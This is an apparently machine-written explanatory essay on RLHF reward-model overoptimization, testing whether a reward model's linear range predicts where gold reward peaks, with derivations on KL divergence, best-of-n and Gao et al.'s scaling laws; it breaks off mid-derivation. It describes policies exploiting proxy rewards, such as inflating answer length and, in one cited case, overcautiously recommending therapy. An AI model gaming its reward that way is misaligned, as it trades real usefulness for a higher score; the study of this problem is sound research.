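# Can a reward model's local linearity and saturation predict where overoptimization begins?

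## Reward models, optimization against them, and what "dose" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as being helpful in conversation. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any prompt and response a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The model trained in this last step is called the policy, and the reference policy is the same model before that step.

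A reward model's score is an estimate of response quality, and its developers could check it only on the kinds of responses they had collected. Training against the score isn't limited to those kinds of responses, and it tends to keep raising the score for as long as it runs. Beyond some point, the responses may get worse while the score still rises. The question is whether developers can predict that point from measurements made inside the reward model.

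### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Take two responses A and B to one prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B). The model sets the probability that a judge prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize −log P(preferred over rejected), averaged over the collected pairs.

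Only differences between scores affect the probabilities here. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of zero therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models are not comparable until someone fixes an origin and a unit for both.

The logistic function is applied in the reward model's training loss, but not to the score r that the policy receives. Leads of 5 and 10 both correspond to a preference above 99%, so comparisons provide almost no training signal to separate them. The policy is trained on r itself, however, so a lead of 10 counts twice as much as a lead of 5. Optimization therefore pushes the policy toward large scores, where the data constrain the reward model least.

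The score comes out of the network in a simple way. The reward model is usually a language model whose next-word output its makers have replaced with a single linear layer, the readout. The network processes the prompt and response and computes a vector of activations, the hidden state, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The readout takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token, h, and returns a weighted sum of its entries. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write this out as a dot product, in essence

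r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response and w the readout's weights.

So the score is exactly linear in the last hidden state, h, no matter how far h moves. If a reward model "ceases to be linear", the nonlinearity must come from the mapping to h from the text or from a hidden state in a lower layer. The score changes only when h moves along w, so two responses can have equal scores even if their hidden states are far apart. An ordinary score therefore does not prove that the hidden state is similar to those the reward model produced in training.

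### Two ways to raise the score

The first way is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training then maximizes

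average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. The coefficient λ is the penalty per nat.

The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, an operation known as exponential tilting. When λ is small, the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.04, a value from one of the experiments below, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's relative odds by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A finite training run may stop far short of that optimum, but it moves in that direction. With λ at zero, the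 objective has no penalty, and only the length of the run and any limit the algorithm puts on each step hold the policy back.

The second way, best-of-n sampling, does not change the policy's weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection. The selected response always comes from the reference policy, though at large n it may be one that the policy writes very rarely.

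### Proxy reward, gold reward and the case of length

The proxy reward is the score that optimization raises. What people actually want is harder to measure, because each policy tested needs a new round of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized against those models, and measured the resulting quality with the large model's score, called the gold reward. Typically the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This second phase is overoptimization, and its onset is the dose at which gold reward peaks. Gold reward is still a stand-in for what people want, and as Gao and colleagues note, such an experiment would not reveal a gap between the labels and what people really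 intend.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, but earning more of it no longer brings the policy closer to the intended goal. Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" for a reward model that fails to generalize to unseen prompts and responses, but here the word always refers to the policy.

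Length is the best-documented case of a proxy that policies exploit. Longer answers are often better because they have room for explanation and evidence, and people tend to prefer them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three sets of comparisons, covering long-form question answering, technical questions and conversation. The longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. Reward models trained on these data magnified this mild preference. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. This seems to be because the models gave close to even odds on most of the training pairs, and the pairs they learned to predict confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won.

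PPO then increased the average response on the long-form questions from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in proxy reward remained, compared with 27% for conversation and 53% for the technical questions. Language models acting as judges still preferred the trained policy's answers in all three settings, and a policy rewarded only for length, up to a target, did about as well. The team concedes that the judges may themselves be biased toward long answers. Taken at face value, the results show that the reward model had largely reduced quality to length, and that the policy lengthened its answers over a range where doing so still improved quality.

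The fall comes with further optimization. Gao and colleagues describe it with a thought experiment in which longer responses are always better in the training data. The reward model generalizes this to all lengths, and optimization pushes responses to lengths at which it is no longer true. They also saw policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses under plain PPO grew until they approached the model's maximum generation length.

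A reward model's score need not rise linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped. The bias can also favor short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using concise and padded versions of correct answers. An older model scored the padded versions higher, while several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalized padding enough to score some short wrong answers above long correct ones. In both kinds of model, the bias shrank when the team removed a single direction from the last hidden state, the average difference between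 padded and concise answers. This suggests that length is approximately a direction in hidden space, and that a policy's answers move along it as they get longer.

### The dose picture

Overoptimization can be described in the terms of a drug trial. The dose is how far optimization has moved the policy's outputs, measured in a stated unit such as d, the square root of the KL divergence, or standard deviations of proxy reward. The response is how reward changes as the dose grows, and it has to be tracked separately for gold and proxy reward because the problem is that the two diverge. The validated range is the span of scores and hidden states covered by the held-out comparisons on which the developers tested the reward model. The limit is the largest dose the developers allow.

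RLHF as commonly practiced has the first two of these and is vague about the others. People quote a reward model's accuracy on a held-out test, the share of pairs in which it ranks the preferred response higher, without saying over what range of responses that accuracy holds. A KL penalty discourages a further dose but sets no limit on it, because a large enough gain in proxy reward will always outweigh the penalty.

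The claim to test is that overoptimization begins when the policy's responses leave the region where the reward model behaves linearly. If we take the hidden state of a typical response, at a layer below the last, and move it in some direction, the score at first changes as its slope at the starting point predicts. The linear range is the distance at which the score departs from that prediction by a set fraction, such as a tenth. If the claim holds, gold reward should peak at about the dose that moves responses past this distance, and reward models with longer linear ranges should withstand larger doses before overoptimization begins.

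The comparisons used to train and test the reward model mostly involve responses like the reference policy's own, so people's choices constrain, at least roughly, how the score reacts to small changes near those responses. Further away, no comparison constrains the score, and it depends on how the network happens to curve. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. If the proxy were gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting on it would make gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy predicts, but never fall.

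A policy can leave the training distribution without leaving the reward model's linear range. If a reward model's score rose linearly with length without limit, a policy could overoptimize it indefinitely by writing longer responses. Gold reward would level off and then fall while the proxy score kept rising linearly. Using the linear range to predict the onset of overoptimization therefore assumes that the proxy begins to bend at roughly the dose where true quality does, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. An obvious alternative is that onset depends on leaving the range where the reward model was validated, whether or not the score is linear beyond it. The claim that linear range predicts onset fails if gold reward regularly peaks while responses are still well inside that range, or keeps rising long after they have left it. The claim would also be of little use if linear range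 predicted onset no better than something easier to measure, such as the reward model's size or held-out accuracy.

### Choosing text is not editing activations

KL divergence is only loosely comparable to a drug dose. Doubling a drug's dose gives twice as much of the same substance, but two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy may have changed in quite different ways, one toward longer answers and the other toward flattery.

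Activation steering is a closer comparison. It replaces a network's hidden state h with h + m·u, where u is a fixed vector and m is the steering strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives essentially this definition. The strength m is a dose in the ordinary sense, and steering research has borrowed terms from pharmacology, such as "potency" and "efficacy" in the full title of *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026). The curves can also look alike. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the trait a vector is meant to produce grows stronger and then weaker as m increases.

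The likeness fails where it matters most for the claim, because a policy can't edit the reward model's activations. It only chooses text, so it can reach only the hidden states that some text produces. With steering, one could add t·w to the last hidden state and raise the score by t times the squared length of w, for any t. A policy can't raise the score indefinitely, because a given prompt and maximum length allow only finitely many responses, and one of them has the highest score.

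Part of the difference between the two kinds of movement has been proved. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that almost surely no prompt produces the same hidden state as steering does. For networks with smooth activation functions, the squared distance between the steered state on one prompt and the ordinary state on another is an analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so for weights drawn at random an exact match has probability zero. Ordinary training preserves this property, and because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is still zero. Even a steering vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

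The theorem covers only exact matches. Even though texts produce finitely many states, one of them could still be close enough to a steered state for every practical purpose. Mishra and colleagues looked for such texts in three language models and found none that came close to the steered states they tried, but no search can cover all prompts. They also tested only models that generate text. Reward models usually share the same architecture up to the readout, so the argument should carry over to them, though that is an inference.

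This difference matters for the claim about onset in two ways. A researcher who pushes a reward model's hidden state along a direction until the score stops changing linearly may have found a bend that no response ever reaches. And when a policy changes its responses, many features change at once, so the responses may leave the linear range along a direction that nobody tested. A linear range found by editing is therefore a property of the network, and it bears on overoptimization only to the extent that the policy's actual responses produce hidden states in the region the edits covered.

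## Measuring how far a policy has been optimized

To say where overoptimization begins, we need a measure of how far the policy has been optimized. There are five candidates: training steps, KL divergence, its square root d, the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, and the distance the responses have moved in the reward model's hidden space. The last four are interchangeable in an idealized case, but not in real training runs.

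### Training steps

Steps are the easiest unit to count but hard to compare across runs. The size of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and any limit the algorithm puts on each update. Even with those held fixed, it also depends on the policy. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

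Small policy updates can also add up to a large amount of optimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tracked the KL divergence between each policy and the one just before it. PPO kept this divergence bounded even in runs that went on to overoptimize.

### KL divergence and its square root

KL divergence is the usual choice because it depends on the policy's outputs and not on how the policy was trained. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so people estimate it. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum, over its tokens, of the average divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The simplest estimate averages the difference in log-probability over a sample of the policy's responses. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is less noisy because it computes the divergence over the full vocabulary at each position, so the only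 remaining randomness comes from which responses were sampled. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that this adds almost no computation.

The total KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows with response length. If a policy differs from the reference policy by 0.05 nats per token, its KL divergence is 5 nats at 100 tokens. If its answers grow to 230 tokens, as the long-form answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiments did, the total rises to 11.5 nats even though the per-token divergence is unchanged. Readers can therefore learn little from a published KL figure unless they know whether it is per token or per response.

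KL divergence also grows with the square of a small change in the policy. Take a policy that chooses between two openings with equal probability. Moving it to 60–40 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 70–30, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in its runs. The reference policy has not been optimized for reward, so a small change to it should alter reward in proportion to the change, and therefore to √KL. The reason for using d is that it behaves more like a distance than KL divergence does.

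Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. This suggests that the policy moved steadily in a consistent direction, because updates in unrelated directions would be expected to increase KL divergence only in proportion to steps.

A large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length, drops the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It can do without the penalty because it rewards answers by checking them against known solutions, so there is no reward model to exploit. A given KL divergence also doesn't mean the same thing for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that the KL divergence a run can reach while remaining stable varies with model size. But Gao and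 colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both of their policy sizes. They kept the reward model and the method fixed, and KL divergence is most reliable as a measure of optimization under those conditions.

### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives KL divergence from n alone. Rank each response by u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

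KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

Gao and colleagues took this formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It treats u as continuous, which is reasonable only if no single response has an appreciable probability. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and grows without limit as n increases.

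The error is small when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. Answers of a paragraph or more usually meet this condition, but one-word answers and multiple-choice letters do not. For example, Gao and colleagues show a riddle to which "A sponge" is a good answer, and a model might well give that answer several times in a thousand draws. On such prompts, the formula would place the peak in gold reward at too high a KL divergence.

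Beirami and colleagues propose a correction for these cases, based on the probability ε that the reference policy gives to the selected response. Their estimate is close to the formula when nε is small, and levels off near log(1/ε) when nε is large. That limit is the KL divergence from the reference policy of a policy that always gives the selected response. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true KL divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this, but they have not proved it.

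### How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

The link between KL divergence and proxy reward is simplest when the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(r/λ). Completing the square gives

exp(−(r − μ)² / 2s²) · exp(r/λ) ∝ exp(−(r − μ − s²/λ)² / 2s²).

The tilted scores are again normal with the same standard deviation, and their mean is higher by s²/λ. In standard deviations, the shift is m = s/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal spread is half the squared distance between their means in standard deviations, so

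KL = m²/2, and therefore m = √(2·KL) = √2 · d.

With s = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 2 nats. With the earlier value of λ = 0.04, it gains 25 standard deviations at 312 nats. No real collection of texts is likely to contain responses with scores that high. The tilted policy would concentrate on the highest-scoring texts long before then, so the normal approximation is useful only for gains of a few standard deviations.

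No policy can do better than tilting at the same KL divergence. Let Q be the reference policy, P any other policy and f any function of the response. Tilting Q by exp(f) gives a third policy, Q_f, and writing out its KL divergence from P gives

KL(P ‖ Q_f) = KL(P ‖ Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[exp(f)],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. The left side cannot be negative, so

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

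This is the entropy inequality. Now set f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. When scores under Q are normal, the last term is t²s²/2, and dividing by t gives

average gain in reward ≤ KL/t + t·s²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/s, where it equals s√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this argument for gold reward in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the straight line they saw might be such an upper limit. With somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound gains a term proportional to KL divergence itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies errors so heavy-tailed that a KL penalty does not limit them.

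The standard deviation has to be computed among responses to the same prompt. A policy has no control over its prompts, so it can't raise its reward by exploiting score differences between them. Dividing by a standard deviation pooled over all prompts would include those differences and make the dose look smaller than it is.

### Best-of-n in numbers

The table applies these results to best-of-n with normally distributed scores. The expected best score is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, which has no simple formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for n = 10 and n = 100, and numerical integration gives the third. The last column shows how many of 200,000 responses sampled from the reference policy would score above the expected best score.

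| n | KL (nats) | d | Expected best score (SDs) | Bound √(2·KL) (SDs) | Responses above the expected best, of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.67 | about 12,400 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 2.69 | about 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 | about 120 |

Best-of-n achieves 92% to 94% of the largest possible gain. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.91 nats for a shift that exact tilting would achieve with 5.25. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to exact tilting by drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution. For uniformly distributed scores, it is within 0.007 nats of exact tilting at equal reward. Nobody can sample from the exactly tilted policy, because that would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. A researcher can instead cover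 a range of doses by selecting among samples, without training a new policy for each value of λ.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the best-of-n curve gives some indication of their shape. In the table, which assumes normal scores, the ratio of expected best score to d rises slightly, from 1.30 to 1.33. Gao and colleagues found that their best-of-n proxy reward curves instead bent slightly downward when plotted against d. This suggests an upper tail thinner than a normal distribution's, in which case the counts in the last column would be too high.

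### How much validation data is left

About 120 of the 200,000 responses lie above 3.24 standard deviations, and only about 6 lie above 4. Collecting 100 responses above 5 standard deviations by plain sampling would take about 350 million draws.

The shortage is worse for comparisons than for single responses. If the 200,000 responses were split into 100,000 random pairs, each pair answering one prompt, the expected number of pairs with both responses scoring above 3.24 would be about 0.04, so there would probably be none. A policy optimized to that level chooses among responses that score this high, but held-out accuracy on randomly sampled pairs provides almost no evidence about whether the reward model ranks them correctly.

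Developers can fill the gap by collecting more comparisons of high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues attributed their reward models' poor calibration at high scores to a lack of such data, and collected new comparisons from responses chosen by best-of-n and from policies already trained with RLHF. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly on the original data, 70% on the best-of-n data and 67% on the data from trained policies. Accuracy therefore fell toward the top of the range, though this may be partly because good responses are harder to tell apart.

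Their work also shows that one policy can be optimized further on some prompts than on others. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the trained policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, but on ordinary requests for help they were still well within the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while probably underoptimizing for helpfulness. Some of their earlier policies had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A single KL figure averaged over all prompts would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

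Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the useful dose from the amount of training data. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. However cleverly a policy uses those comparisons, its average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

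s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is now the standard deviation of gold reward. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, more KL divergence does not raise the ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is 5.3 nats, which caps the gain at about 3.3 standard deviations. The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here. It means that comparing some responses reveals nothing about the rest, whereas real reward models generalize from one answer to another, and p is not something developers can read off a dataset. The logarithm is probably more informative than the number. A tenfold increase in data adds at most 2.3 nats to the useful dose.

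### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning and best-of-n against the same reward models and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence. Gold reward rose and later fell at higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Their largest best-of-n experiment, with n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats. Bai and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning runs as typically staying below 100 nats, and best-of-n would need an n of about 10⁴⁴ to reach 100 nats.

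KL divergence counts every change in the policy's output, including changes that don't affect the reward model's score. Suppose a policy makes 20 independent stylistic choices in each answer, such as "however" or "but", and the reference policy picks each option with probability 1/2. If training makes the policy pick the same option every time for all 20, KL divergence rises by 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats. If those choices don't affect the reward model's score, proxy reward stays the same.

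An exact identity separates the two kinds of change. For any prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL between the two policies' score distributions + average KL between their responses at equal score.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting select on the score alone. They preserve the reference policy's proportions among responses with equal scores, so the second term is zero. Under reinforcement learning, the second term can be positive. The reward applies to the whole response, so an update can reinforce accidental features along with those that earned the score. Each update starts from the previous policy, so these accidental changes can accumulate. The extra KL divergence comes from the training process rather than the objective, whose exact optimum is the tilted policy.

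The second term can include harmful changes, because the reward model may give the same score to responses that differ in ways people care about, such as whether a confident statement is true. A small KL divergence can also be misleading because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. For example, a policy that moves by 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others has an average KL divergence of only 0.05 nats.

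Gao and colleagues found that the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n were much more similar when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then peaked at a higher gold reward. When they varied only the strength of the KL penalty, however, gold reward depended only on KL divergence. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward. Proxy reward therefore seems to be the better unit for comparing methods, and KL divergence for comparing runs of one method.

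Another weakness of measuring optimization in proxy reward is that the reward comes from the model whose reliability is in question. If the score flattens while the responses keep changing, the measured amount of optimization will appear to have stopped growing.

### Distance in the reward model's hidden space

The last candidate is how far the policy's responses have moved the reward model's hidden state. For a given prompt, this is the Mahalanobis distance, D, between the average hidden state over the policy's responses and the average over the reference policy's responses. This distance scales the difference in each direction by the reference policy's spread, because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others.

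At the last layer, D fits between the other units. The score is w · h, so the gain in proxy reward, m, counts only movement that changes that one weighted sum, while D counts movement in every direction. If the reference policy's hidden states are normally distributed, the entropy inequality applies to them as it did to scores, and

m ≤ D ≤ √(2·KL).

Exponential tilting makes the KL divergence, D²/2 and m²/2 equal. For a trained policy, the gaps between them show how the policy has changed. For example, if a policy has a KL divergence of 50 nats, a D of 6 and an m of 3, the movement of the average hidden state accounts for D²/2, or 18 nats. That includes the m²/2, or 4.5 nats, accounted for by the gain in score. The other 32 nats come from changes that do not show up in the average hidden state.

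D can also mislead. It depends on the reward model and the layer, so two reward models will give different doses for the same policy. It can also miss movement when half the responses shift one way and half the other, because the average stays the same. But linear range is a distance in hidden space, so any test of whether it predicts onset has to express the dose in this unit at some point. The imagined policy shows why proxy reward alone is not enough. A score 3 standard deviations above average is unusual but can occur in a large validation set, while a hidden state displaced by twice that distance may be in a region that no validation comparison covers.

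## Finding where gold reward peaks

Researchers find where overoptimization begins by measuring gold reward at many doses. The usual procedure comes from Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 results are still the baseline for later work.

### The experiment, step by step

1. Choose a gold model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.
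2. Label comparisons with it. They sampled pairs of responses from the reference policy and marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held out for testing.
3. Train proxies on the labels. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize against each proxy. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n with n up to 60,000.
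5. Score the resulting responses with both models, after shifting each model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this mimics reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

One pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the expected gold reward of best-of-n at every n up to N. The responses are ranked by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. If n of them are drawn at random, best-of-n picks the response at rank i when that response is drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 below it. This has probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, weight each response's gold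 reward by this probability to get the expected gold reward. The estimate is least reliable when n is close to N, because at n = N it depends on a single response per prompt.

The peak appears only in averages over many prompts. On the riddle about the sponge, for example, Gao and colleagues recorded a gold reward of 0.48 at n = 10, −0.34 at n = 100 and 0.55 at n = 30,000. A prediction of where overoptimization begins therefore applies to the average, and individual prompts may behave quite differently.

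### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described gold reward under best-of-n and another described it under reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of KL divergence, and α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly its curve bends downward.

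Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d* = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting each d* into its reward formula gives the height of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · d* |
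| Gold reward returns to zero at | 2 · d* | 2.72 · d* |
| KL range within 5% of the maximum, relative to KL at the peak | 0.60 to 1.50 | 0.49 to 1.78 |

(One plot in the original paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score. It is the location of the maximum.)

Both curves are flat at the top, as the last row of the table shows, so the peak is hard to locate. If gold reward is known only to within 5%, the highest KL divergence at which the peak could lie is 2.5 times the lowest under best-of-n, and 3.6 times the lowest under reinforcement learning. Noise also exaggerates the fall after the peak, because the highest of many noisy points is usually too high. Wang and colleagues simulated training runs in which gold reward never truly declined. Comparing the highest raw point with the end of the run gave an apparent fall of 0.09 standard deviations on average, and smoothing the curve first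 reduced this to 0.02.

Under reinforcement learning, the peak's location is also very sensitive to β, so a modest error in estimating β produces a large error in the predicted onset. If α/β is 2.5, d* is 4.5 and the peak is at 20 nats. Reducing β by a fifth raises α/β to 3.125 and moves the peak to 70 nats. Gao and colleagues could fit proxies of every size with the same α, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew, so larger proxies peak later.

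The formulas have reasonable evidence behind them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted gold reward well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

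### Proxy reward past the peak

Proxy reward had no such peak, and at high KL divergence it grew roughly in proportion to d under both methods. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted it well. Curves fitted at low KL divergence consistently underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL divergence.

The claim that overoptimization begins where the reward model stops being linear is about how the score changes with the hidden state. It can therefore still hold even though proxy reward was growing almost linearly with d when gold reward fell. Under best-of-n, the proxy curve depends only on how the reference policy's scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the curve will be nearly straight whatever the network does internally. Applying an increasing function that flattens at the top to the scores would bend the proxy curve without changing which response wins,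 so the gold curve and its peak would stay the same. The average proxy reward is therefore weak evidence about linearity in hidden space, and a developer who watched it for a bend would not have found the onset in these experiments.

Where gold reward peaks seems to depend more on the reward model than on the policy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although the larger policy started from better answers and had less to gain. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters instead of 12 million. Only two policy sizes were compared, but if the pattern holds more widely, it is a good reason to look for predictors of onset inside the reward model.

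### Noise and distribution shift

Gold reward can fall short of proxy reward for two main reasons. One is that optimization selects for errors in the proxy along with real quality. Let X be a response's gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward among responses with proxy reward c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

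If X and Z have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. This fraction is the same at every score, so such noise slows the rise of gold reward without reversing it.

Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when Z is bounded and the bound is small. The slope can also be worked out exactly. When X is normal, average gold reward changes with c at the rate

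1 − Var(Z | X + Z = c) / Var(X).

If Z always stays within δ of its mean, its variance at any score is at most δ². The slope is then positive at every score if δ is smaller than the standard deviation of gold reward. Best-of-n and exponential tilting select on the score alone, so under these conditions stronger selection always raises average gold reward.

The other reason is distribution shift, as when optimization makes answers longer than those in the training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this shift, and they attribute the difference between α and the slope of proxy reward to noise. This is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the two effects may not separate cleanly. In an online discussion of the work, lead author leogao maintained that some of the noise effect can be separated out but agreed with a skeptical reader that the rest is "a bit blurry".

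Best-of-n samples from the reference policy, which also generated the responses in the training comparisons, so it can only shift the distribution toward rare, high-scoring responses that few comparisons cover. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the reference policy would almost never generate.

Noise can turn the curve down without any distribution shift if it depends on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean μ_R and standard deviation s_R for right answers, and μ_W and s_W for wrong ones. The highest of many normal scores is roughly μ + s√(2 log n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n picks more right answers at first and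 more wrong ones later. The two maxima are equal at about

n = exp((μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(s_W − s_R)²)).

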